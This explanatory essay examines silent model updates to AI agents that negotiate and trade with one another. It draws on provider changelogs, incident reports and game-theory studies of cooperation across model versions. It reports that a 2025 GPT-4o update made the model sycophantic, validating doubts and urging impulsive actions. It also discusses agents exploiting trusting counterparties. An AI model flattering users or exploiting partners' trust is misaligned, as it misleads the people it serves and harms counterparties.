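# Silent model updates among AI agents that deal with one another

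## What is a silent model update, and whom does it affect?

A silent model update is a change to an AI agent that nobody announces to the agents dealing with it. An agent here means a language model, together with its instructions, tools, memory and control code, that acts for a person or an organisation. Companies have begun to let agents ask for quotes, negotiate terms, place orders and share out work, and the other party may well be an agent too. The model inside an agent can change overnight while the agent's name, address and track record stay the same.

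Suppose a restaurant chain's buying agent has dealt for seven months with a packaging supplier's agent. Each month, the buying agent sends an honest forecast of the next month's volumes, and the supplier's agent replies with an honest delivery time. The buying agent overlooks a pallet that arrives a day late, and the supplier's agent overlooks a late payment. Then one night the supplier's agent starts running on a newer model. In the morning it has the same name, the same address and the same seven months of good ratings, but its first quote is for delivery in eleven days instead of the usual six. The buying agent can't tell whether the factory is busy, the supplier has decided to put pressure on its customer, or a different model that habitually pads its estimates is now writing the messages.

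A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains or serves a model. A deployer runs an agent built on it. The supplier and the restaurant chain are both deployers, and each is the other's counterparty. The supplier has contracts with its provider and with the chain, but the chain usually has no relationship with the supplier's provider. That provider therefore has no reason to know that the chain exists or to warn it about an update.

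### The parts of an agent

"The model changed" is often shorthand for something else. An agent has several parts, and different people can alter them.

| Part | What it does in the supplier's agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the messages and writes the replies | The deployer, by choosing another model; the provider, by putting another model behind the same name |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before any conversation begins: price floor, tone, what to keep confidential | The deployer; also the provider, if the deployer builds on the provider's own agent product |
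| Tools | Look up stock, send invoices, search the web | The deployer; whoever operates the tool |
| Memory | Holds notes and transcripts from earlier orders | The deployer; also the provider, if its code decides what the model gets back |
| Control code | Passes messages between the other parts and decides when to stop | The deployer or the provider, depending on whose code it is |
| Serving set-up | Runs the model: servers, routing, safety filters, the choice of each next word | The provider |

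An agent's tools can change in the middle of a conversation. In OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI runs the control code and customers connect their own tools. According to the 30 October entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers can now replace the whole tool list of a session already under way, and some tools switch at the model's next call. So the supplier could give its agent a feed of competitors' prices between two messages of the same negotiation.

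According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay fixed for a given model name, but the serving set-up can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor. It also says that if customers notice odd behaviour from a previously stable model, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

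OpenAI reported several changes of this kind in 2026. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a more serious image bug and advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. An agent that reads scanned invoices may have read them differently the next day, even though the model's name was the same. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, has automatic monitoring that can stop a conversation for review. To an agent negotiating with it, it would look as if its partner had stopped answering.

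### Snapshots and aliases

A deployer picks a model by sending its name with each request. Some names are snapshots, which the provider promises to keep tied to the same model. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* strongly recommends them for production applications and warns that even snapshots from the same family can give different results.

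It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two generations and calls the resulting confusion a common misconception. OpenAI also uses undated names for both, listing `gpt-5.6-sol` as a snapshot and `gpt-5.6` as an alias that routes to it. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed another undated name, the voice model `gpt-realtime-mini`, to a December 2025 snapshot, and customers who wanted the old model had to request it by its October date.

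OpenAI's terminology is also confusing. It calls `chat-latest` a snapshot but says it will regularly update the underlying model, which makes the name an alias in the sense used here. According to OpenAI's entries, the name first appeared on 5 May 2026 and had received five updates by 24 November, or about one every six weeks. In the May and June entries, it referred to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. From August, it referred to the newest model available to certain paying subscribers. The update of 28 May coincided with a revision of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe as easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. The revised model kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI advises against using `chat-latest` in production, but deployers can still do so.

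Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Stable models "usually don't change". Google switches a "latest" name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, to each new release of that kind of model, which may be a stable, preview or experimental version. It promises two weeks' notice by email before the switch, but only for breaking changes. It does not define "breaking" there, but in software the word usually means that existing programs will fail. A new model that only bargains harder than the old one would not be a breaking change in that sense.

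Even if the restaurant chain follows all of this advice, pins its own agent to a snapshot and tests every change, its supplier's agent will still change. A pin holds only for the agent of the deployer who sets it, and only until the provider retires the snapshot. If the chain buys from ten suppliers whose agents each use a different alias that moves about as often as `chat-latest`, one of those agents will change every four days on average. The chain could learn from public changelogs that an alias had moved, but it would still need to know whether its supplier uses that alias, which is a detail of the supplier's own code.

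People who work on this risk tend to look at it from the deployer's side. FINOS's *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, an entry in the development version of a threat catalogue from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, covers providers who retrain, re-prompt or rebuild their models without saying so, or who change default settings, so that behaviour shifts although the inputs stay the same. The entry describes the problem well. Its remedies include pinning versions, testing before release, monitoring and collecting human feedback, but a firm applies them all to its own agents, and none gives its trading partners information about changes in those agents.

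### Who knows about the change

How much trouble an update causes depends a good deal on who hears of it.

Often the deployer knows about the update but the counterparty doesn't. The supplier may have chosen the newer model, rewritten the system prompt to protect its margins, or read the provider's email about the change. It could test the new agent before letting it negotiate. It could also exploit the chain's ignorance, because the new agent keeps the goodwill built up over seven months under the same name. The chain can at least ask what happened, and the supplier knows enough to answer.

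Sometimes neither side knows that the model has changed. Perhaps the provider moved an alias and the supplier never read the changelog, or the provider changed something in the serving set-up that it didn't think worth mentioning. Asking the supplier doesn't help in these cases and can mislead, because the supplier will sincerely reply that it has changed nothing, and the chain may conclude that the eleven-day quote was deliberate.

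When both sides know about the update, it is no longer silent. The chain can place a smaller first order, reconfirm the standing terms and treat an odd quote as a possible quirk of the new model. But somebody has to pass the news from the provider to the chain, and normally only the supplier has a contract with both.

In practice, a provider can announce an update in a changelog, but only people who read the changelog will learn of it. The provider may also be unaware that anything has changed, as happened for several weeks in 2025.

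### Documented cases

In 2023, outside researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and UC Berkeley, measured the effect of updates by giving identical prompts to versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from three months apart. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. On a test of following instructions when extracting answers, it fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52.0% to 10.0%. Panin explains that the newer version put extra formatting around its code, which broke the programs that received it. He heads a company that builds computing equipment for AI, and he cites these figures in an argument for running models on one's own machines. GPT-4 may have been writing code as well as before,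 but the receiving programs could not use it in that format. A counterparty's agent can have the same problem when an update changes the format of the output it receives.

Those figures come from comparing two versions directly. Providers' own reports describe how changes affected people already relying on the model. The best-known example is GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update completed on 25 April made the model markedly more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not announce it proactively. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. Within a week,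 ChatGPT users had dealt with the old model, the new one, and the new one under altered instructions, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released five major updates under that name in a year.

OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI missed or misjudged the change even though it had staff, test suites and user data. A counterparty that sees only its own exchanges with one agent is much less able to detect or assess such a change.

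Anthropic's trouble in the late summer of 2025 involved no new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a spell of poor answers to three bugs in the serving set-up:

1. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version that could take in much longer texts. At first the error hit 0.8% of requests. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong place.
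2. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
3. Also in late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each next word, and the rewrite exposed an older fault in a compiler. The model's most probable word could drop out of consideration altogether, but only under certain conditions, so that the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

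The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. This may be the most awkward detail in the report for agents that deal with one another, because two customers of the same supplier could have disagreed completely about its agent and both been right. The rate of misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

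Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from ordinary feedback, and its evaluations didn't detect the fault, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page for customers, announced that the company had identified the root causes. For much of that time, neither the provider, the deployers nor the deployers' counterparties knew what was wrong.

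*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that Anthropic made in the spring of 2026 to the layers around the model. They affected Claude Code, its programming agent, as well as Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. On 4 March, after users complained of long waits, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users then complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped code to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug made the code keep clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt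 that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed longer replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Some of these changes were more silent than others. Anthropic told users about the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, though most left the setting where it was. The bug that discarded reasoning surprised everyone, including Anthropic. Anthropic does not mention announcing the 100-word cap when it went live. The changes did not affect the API, which gives customers direct access to the models. A deployer calling Opus 4.6 with its own control code noticed nothing in those weeks, while one relying on Anthropic's control code could have had a forgetful agent, even though the model's weights were the same.

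All these accounts come from the companies responsible, which published them after many users had complained, so they leave out changes that nobody noticed. The complaints came from people chatting with a model or writing code with it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looked at what happened to an agent on the other side of a deal. The incidents show that such changes occur, how long they can last and how hard they can be for even the provider to detect. Describing how they affect a relationship between two agents takes a little game theory.

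### Cooperation, reciprocity and convention

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a relationship in which both sides are tempted to cheat. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The buying agent could cooperate by sending an honest forecast or defect by inflating it to reserve capacity. The supplier's agent chooses between giving an honest delivery time and a padded one. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other side does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have received by cooperating.

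Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile through reciprocity, where each side cooperates only if the other has done so in the past. The simplest version, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A harsher version cooperates until the other player first defects, then always defects. Suppose the supplier's agent faces a buyer that uses the harsher version, and after each round there is a probability *p* that another will follow. Steady cooperation earns the supplier's agent 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − *p*) in expectation. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. This calculation depends on how the buyer will respond, which in practice the supplier's agent has to predict from earlier rounds. If the buyer's model has changed in the meantime,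 a different model played some or all of those rounds.

A convention is a shared way of acting that works because each side expects the other to follow it, although a different one would have worked as well. For example, a supplier's agent might always end a quote with a line saying when the offer lapses, and the buying agent might come to treat a quote without that line as a draft. They could equally have settled on the reverse. Nobody wrote the rule down. Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it gives neither side a reason to break it, but it can still be broken by accident. A cap of 100 words on final replies, like the one Anthropic added in April 2026, might be enough to make the supplier's agent drop the line, and the buying agent would then file firm offers as drafts.

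## Do successive versions of a model treat other agents differently?

Successive versions of a model often treat other agents differently, sometimes by a wide margin. Researchers usually measure the difference by having an older and a newer version play the same games and comparing their choices. Each version starts afresh with its own opponents, and nobody replaces one with the other partway through. Such a test can show that a supplier's new model is less cooperative than its old one, but not how the switch affects goodwill built up over months of dealings with another agent.

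*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games, ten of which test cooperation. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games (each player decides how much to pay into a common pot), and the other three involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that gets too crowded. Before every move, the model read the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds (usually ten) and a record of the rounds so far. It then chose between two options with meaningless names, such as J and F, because a word like "cooperate" might have swayed it. The models had no system prompt.

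Affonso had sixteen mostly cheaper models play each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with five trials planned for each combination of game and opponent. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. The results for Anthropic's larger models therefore show only how they treat simple scripts.

### Cooperation from one version to the next

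The models behaved much alike in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination rates, for instance, all fell between 62% and 85%. They differed more in the ten cooperation games, where their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemma experiments, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

The table lists successive versions of several model lines. The last two columns show how often a model cooperated immediately after its opponent cooperated or defected.

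| Line | Model | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
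| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

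Affonso highlights a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Cooperation also fell sharply between models of the same class, about eight-fold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini (50.3% to 6.3%) and about ten-fold from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5 Nano (15.1% to 1.5%). GPT-5 Mini defected less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, 93.7% of the time compared with 49.7%, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

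Cooperation by OpenAI's full-size models dropped from 53.7% with GPT-4.1 to 23.0% with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% with GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models became more cooperative with each generation, but its Pro model became less so, dropping from 56.2% to 35.7% between versions 3 and 3.1. Affonso says little about these smaller version changes, although they matter most for silent updates because an alias can switch to a new version overnight. The evidence for them is also weaker. The two Pro models played about 60 cooperation games each, and their 95% confidence intervals (47% to 65% and 26% to 46%) are only about one percentage point apart.

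The cooperation rates of Anthropic's larger models were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, though the study covers only one version step each for Sonnet and Opus. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's budget model, cooperated only 39.8% of the time. The study includes no earlier Haiku, so this gap is between model sizes rather than versions. A deployer who moved an agent from Sonnet to Haiku to save money might change its behaviour much more than one who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6.

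The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Haiku faced less cooperative opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in about 72% of rounds and Haiku's in 50%. The models' own play caused some of that difference, since tit for tat copies the other player's last move. But if Haiku had met as many cooperative moves as Opus did and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, compared with 68% for Opus. That would remove a little under half of the gap.

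The fall in cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line barely changes under the same check. GPT-5 Mini met more defection than GPT-4o Mini, but it had also largely stopped returning cooperation. If it had faced the same mix of opponents' moves as GPT-4o Mini, it would still have cooperated only about 7% of the time.

Affonso's trial counts don't add up. The paper reports 54,560 trials for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the larger ones, but a total of 51,906. Its list of trials by model does sum to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the larger ones, so some combinations probably had fewer than the five planned trials. This is unlikely to have produced changes as large as those in the Mini and Flash lines, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

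I would put more weight on those changes within model lines than on Affonso's claim that the provider is the best predictor of cooperation. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's six, but the two companies' averages are only four percentage points apart. If the restaurant chain learned that its supplier's agent ran on an OpenAI model, it would know very little about how cooperative the agent was likely to be.

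### Forgiveness and the last round

An average cooperation rate can hide a change that matters to a partner. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but after an opponent's defection it cooperated only 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the older model. If the supplier's agent ran on the newer model, the chain might get honest delivery times more reliably as long as its own forecasts were honest, but one inflated forecast would almost certainly bring a padded delivery time in return.

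The figures don't show whether the Gemini 3 models would ever return to cooperation after an opponent defects. Affonso calls them "grudge-holders" and likens them to the harsh strategy that never cooperates again after a defection. But tit for tat, which returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does, would also score zero in the column for moves after a defection. Telling the two strategies apart would require following a game for several rounds after a single defection to see whether cooperation resumed.

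Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forgave less often than Sonnet 4.5 (4.1% versus 8.8%), but these rates are based on only roughly nine and 20 forgiving moves. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the oddest profile of the 25 models. It cooperated 14.3% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22.2% after an opponent defected, so an opponent could do better by defecting.

Versions can also differ in how they play the end of a game. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so a player who cares only about points should defect. Both can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. People mostly don't follow it all the way, and about 10% to 20% still cooperate in the final round.

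Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 56.9%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but grants that they may not apply backward induction to these choices.

The two Sonnets better show why averages aren't enough. Their overall results were within two points of each other, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2% of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%. This difference might never appear between two businesses that expect to keep trading, because they have no known last round. Under a supply contract with a fixed end date, it could determine whether the final delivery arrives as promised.

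Extended reasoning made little difference to how often models cooperated on average. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about changes to reasoning settings like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code in March 2026, but Affonso only compared reasoning on with reasoning off, and only in these games.

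### When the model writes a strategy in advance

Other researchers have asked models for a complete plan instead of one move at a time. They then let the plans compete in a simulated population, where successful ones spread.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early example of such a population. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with ten units of a resource and wrote a strategy for giving some of it away. In each round, a donor chose how much to give a partner, who received double that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how their partners had recently behaved, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. After twelve rounds, six new agents replaced the poorer half and wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors.

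Over ten such generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than groups on GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Vallinder and Hughes suggest reading the break between generations as the point when providers switch underperforming agents to new prompts or models. In their experiment, though, the model stayed the same throughout a run and only the strategies changed.

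In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Richard Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied their method to four newer models, two of which are successors to the OpenAI and Anthropic models. For each prompt style, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and a model from the same provider turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs described earlier.

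The matches feed into a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population:

1. The population starts with twelve agents. Each has one of the three attitudes and draws a strategy of that kind at random for every match.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with better odds for those that earn more against the current population.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until all twelve agents have the same attitude.

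An attitude can win by luck alone. If all three attitudes earned the same, each of the twelve original agents would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population. An attitude that began with four agents would then win a third of the time, and one that began with eight would win two thirds. An attitude that wins less often than this is at a disadvantage.

With four agents of each kind and the default prompt, the Anthropic line barely changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations ended up all aggressive in 4% of runs, all cooperative in 49% and all neutral in 47%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 2%, 49% and 49%. In the OpenAI line, all-aggressive outcomes fell from 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini, while all-neutral outcomes rose from 33% to 45% and all-cooperative outcomes stayed at 53%.

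Other starting conditions gave larger differences. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude won under the default prompt. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, much as an honest supplier may sometimes deliver late.

| Model | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
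| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted an aggressive majority better than its predecessor did when there was no noise, but worse when there was. A deployer who tested the new version only without noise would conclude that it was the safer choice.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider matters more than the generation and that the gap between providers exceeds any change within one provider's line of models. The second claim doesn't hold for aggressive outcomes. Between ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, the aggressive share fell by 44 percentage points when aggressive agents began in the majority. The four newer models differ by at most 34 points under the same prompt and starting condition. The paper's widest contrast, 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash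 against 12% for Sonnet 4.6, is between results from two different prompts.

The prompt can also have a large effect. With an aggressive majority and no noise, Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of runs under the default prompt and 59% under a prompt that had the model first criticise and rewrite its own strategies.

Other reasons for caution are that the old and new figures come from separate studies and that GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model used as the successor to a full-size one. Each newer model's results also rest on a single set of 75 strategies per prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar ran every simulation 500 times, which averages out random variation in the evolutionary process but not in which strategies the model wrote.

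### Larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about newer models in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In the first version, from February 2026, they reported that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first. They again used written strategies, but in games for up to 256 players.

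One was a public goods game in which each contribution doubles and everyone shares the result. In a group of *n*, a player who contributes one unit gets back only 2/*n* of it, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Everyone gets two units a round if all contribute and one if nobody does, but each player always earns more by not contributing.

Willis and colleagues compared newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with older ones (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). This comparison is weak evidence about updates because the two sets come from different developers, so no newer model is a successor to an older one.

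Some of the older models may also have looked better because they were worse at following instructions. The researchers told models to write either collective or exploitative strategies. Claude's collective and exploitative strategies differed sharply in the public goods game, and a group of the exploitative ones all ended up defecting. Mistral wrote much the same strategies under either instruction, so telling it to exploit others did little harm. A deployer might reasonably prefer the model that follows instructions, even if the agents it deals with would prefer the other.

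In a game where disaster strikes unless half the group contributes, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed that players would follow a convention, a rota with even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The players couldn't communicate, so the others had no way of knowing about the rota. When they didn't follow it, these strategies "punished" them by defecting, with disastrous results in groups of 16 or more.

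### Why the studies disagree

Some models appear in more than one study, which helps show how much the method matters. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 54.0% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournament, the same model's neutral strategies cooperated in nearly every round against neutral and cooperative strategies. One possible reason is that Affonso's model chose one move at a time, while the tournament used strategies written in advance. Willis and colleagues note earlier research in which models choosing one move at a time could fail to notice even that an opponent was copying them. A model that writes a strategy can include a check for such a pattern. The games also differed, since Affonso's model knew that most of its games would end after ten rounds, while the tournament matches ran for 1,000.

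GPT-5.4 Mini looks like a good partner in one study and a bad one in another. In Zúñiga Bolívar's evenly balanced populations, its aggressive strategies won only 2% of runs. A revised version of the study by Willis and colleagues tests GPT-5.4 Mini in a simulation where users copy the model and instructions of users who earn more. In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game. On a scale where 100% is the best possible result, collective welfare in the public goods game ended at 4%, compared with 65% in groups of four.

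Group size explains much of this. Two players can respond directly to each other's defections, but in a group of 64, withholding a contribution punishes everyone, including those who cooperated, and barely reduces the defector's payoff.

A low share of aggressive wins also doesn't mean that a model treats other agents well. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in only 2.5% of rounds. They earned about 1.1 points a round as a result, while cooperative strategies earned 3 among themselves, so evolution eliminated the aggressive ones. A counterparty that met one of these strategies before it disappeared would have done badly.

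Model size also makes the studies harder to compare. The steepest fall in Affonso's data is in OpenAI's Mini and Nano models, but the study doesn't include GPT-5.4 Mini, so its low figure for GPT-5 Mini and Zúñiga Bolívar's favourable one for GPT-5.4 Mini may both be right. The two studies agree fairly well on Anthropic's Sonnet line, which changed little on average or in balanced populations but did change in the last round and under noise.

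Affonso's set-up is probably the closer match for the supplier's agent, which answers one message at a time. A real agent has a system prompt, however, and Affonso planned to vary the framing and personality prompts but did not do so at scale. An instruction to protect margins or keep long-standing customers happy could shrink the difference between two versions, or enlarge it if one version follows the instruction more closely.

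### The missing history

None of these experiments replaces a model in the middle of a relationship. In Affonso's games, every model began with an empty record and then helped to write the history it responded to. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 10.5% of the time after an opponent's cooperative move, but in most of those games it had been defecting itself. A model that takes over the supplier's agent in month eight would find seven months of honest forecasts and delivery times in memory, half of them written by its predecessor under the same name. The 10.5% figure doesn't show whether the new model would continue that pattern or exploit a trusting customer.

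A model update may not change an agent's behaviour immediately if the old model wrote its strategy as a program that decides, for example, when to offer a discount or forgive a late payment. The new model might keep running that program unchanged. The agent's behaviour would then shift only when someone asked the new model to revise the program, perhaps weeks after the update.

The buying agent also has a history, whereas Affonso's fixed strategies reacted to moves but involved no expectations about a particular partner and no contract to fall back on. To find out how an agent adjusts when its partner changes, an experimenter has to let two agents get used to each other, replace one mid-game, and compare the result with pairs in which neither agent was replaced.

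## What happens to reciprocity when a counterpart is replaced?

No published experiment seems to have run that test with two agents that respond to each other. A few have come close, and game theory can provide part of the answer. The easiest case to start with is an agent that knows its partner might change but won't be told when that happens.

### The risk of replacement

Suppose the buying agent and the supplier's agent play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both use the harsher strategy, which never forgives a defection. At the start of each round, there is a probability *h* that an update silently turns the supplier's agent into one that always defects. The buying agent values a point in the next round at *d* points now. The discount factor *d* is below one and can reflect both impatience and the chance that trading will stop.

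Let *V* be what continued cooperation is worth to the buying agent. With probability 1 − *h*, its partner hasn't changed, so it gets 3 points now and faces the same situation next round, which is worth *dV* today. With probability *h*, it gets nothing in the round of the swap and 1 point in every later round, because both agents then defect. Those later points are worth *d*/(1 − *d*). Therefore:

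*V* = (1 − *h*)(3 + *dV*) + *hd*/(1 − *d*)

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = [3(1 − *h*) + *hd*/(1 − *d*)] / [1 − *d*(1 − *h*)]

If the buying agent defects now, it gets 5 points from an unchanged partner or 1 from a changed one, and mutual defection follows either way. Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − *h*) + *h* + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation is worthwhile if *V* is at least this large, which simplifies to 4*d*(1 − *h*)² ≥ 2 − *h*. With no risk of replacement, *d* must be at least one half, as before. When *d* is 0.9, cooperation is worthwhile for any *h* up to just under 0.32. When *d* is 0.6, the limit is about 0.11.

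These limits are easier to meet when rounds are short. Suppose the supplier uses an alias that moves to a new model about every six weeks, as OpenAI's `chat-latest` did in 2026. If the chain orders monthly, roughly three rounds in four will bring an update. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 42% of updates produce a constant defector when *d* is 0.9, or about 15% when *d* is 0.6. If the chain orders daily, the risk per round is well below both limits, at about 2.5% even if every update produces a defector.

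Even a smaller risk makes the relationship less valuable. When *d* is 0.9, a 5% risk per round reduces the value of cooperating from 30 points to 22.8, while the value of defecting now barely changes, from 14 to 13.8. The buying agent would still cooperate, but it would have much less to lose by defecting.

Part of the damage comes from the swaps being unannounced. If the supplier's agent honestly announced each swap before that round's move, the buying agent could defect immediately and get 1 point instead of nothing. In every round without an announcement, it would also know that it was still dealing with the old version. Cooperating would then score at least as well as defecting whenever *d*(1 − *h*) is at least one half. That raises the highest tolerable risk from 0.32 to 0.44 when *d* is 0.9, and from 0.11 to 0.17 when *d* is 0.6.

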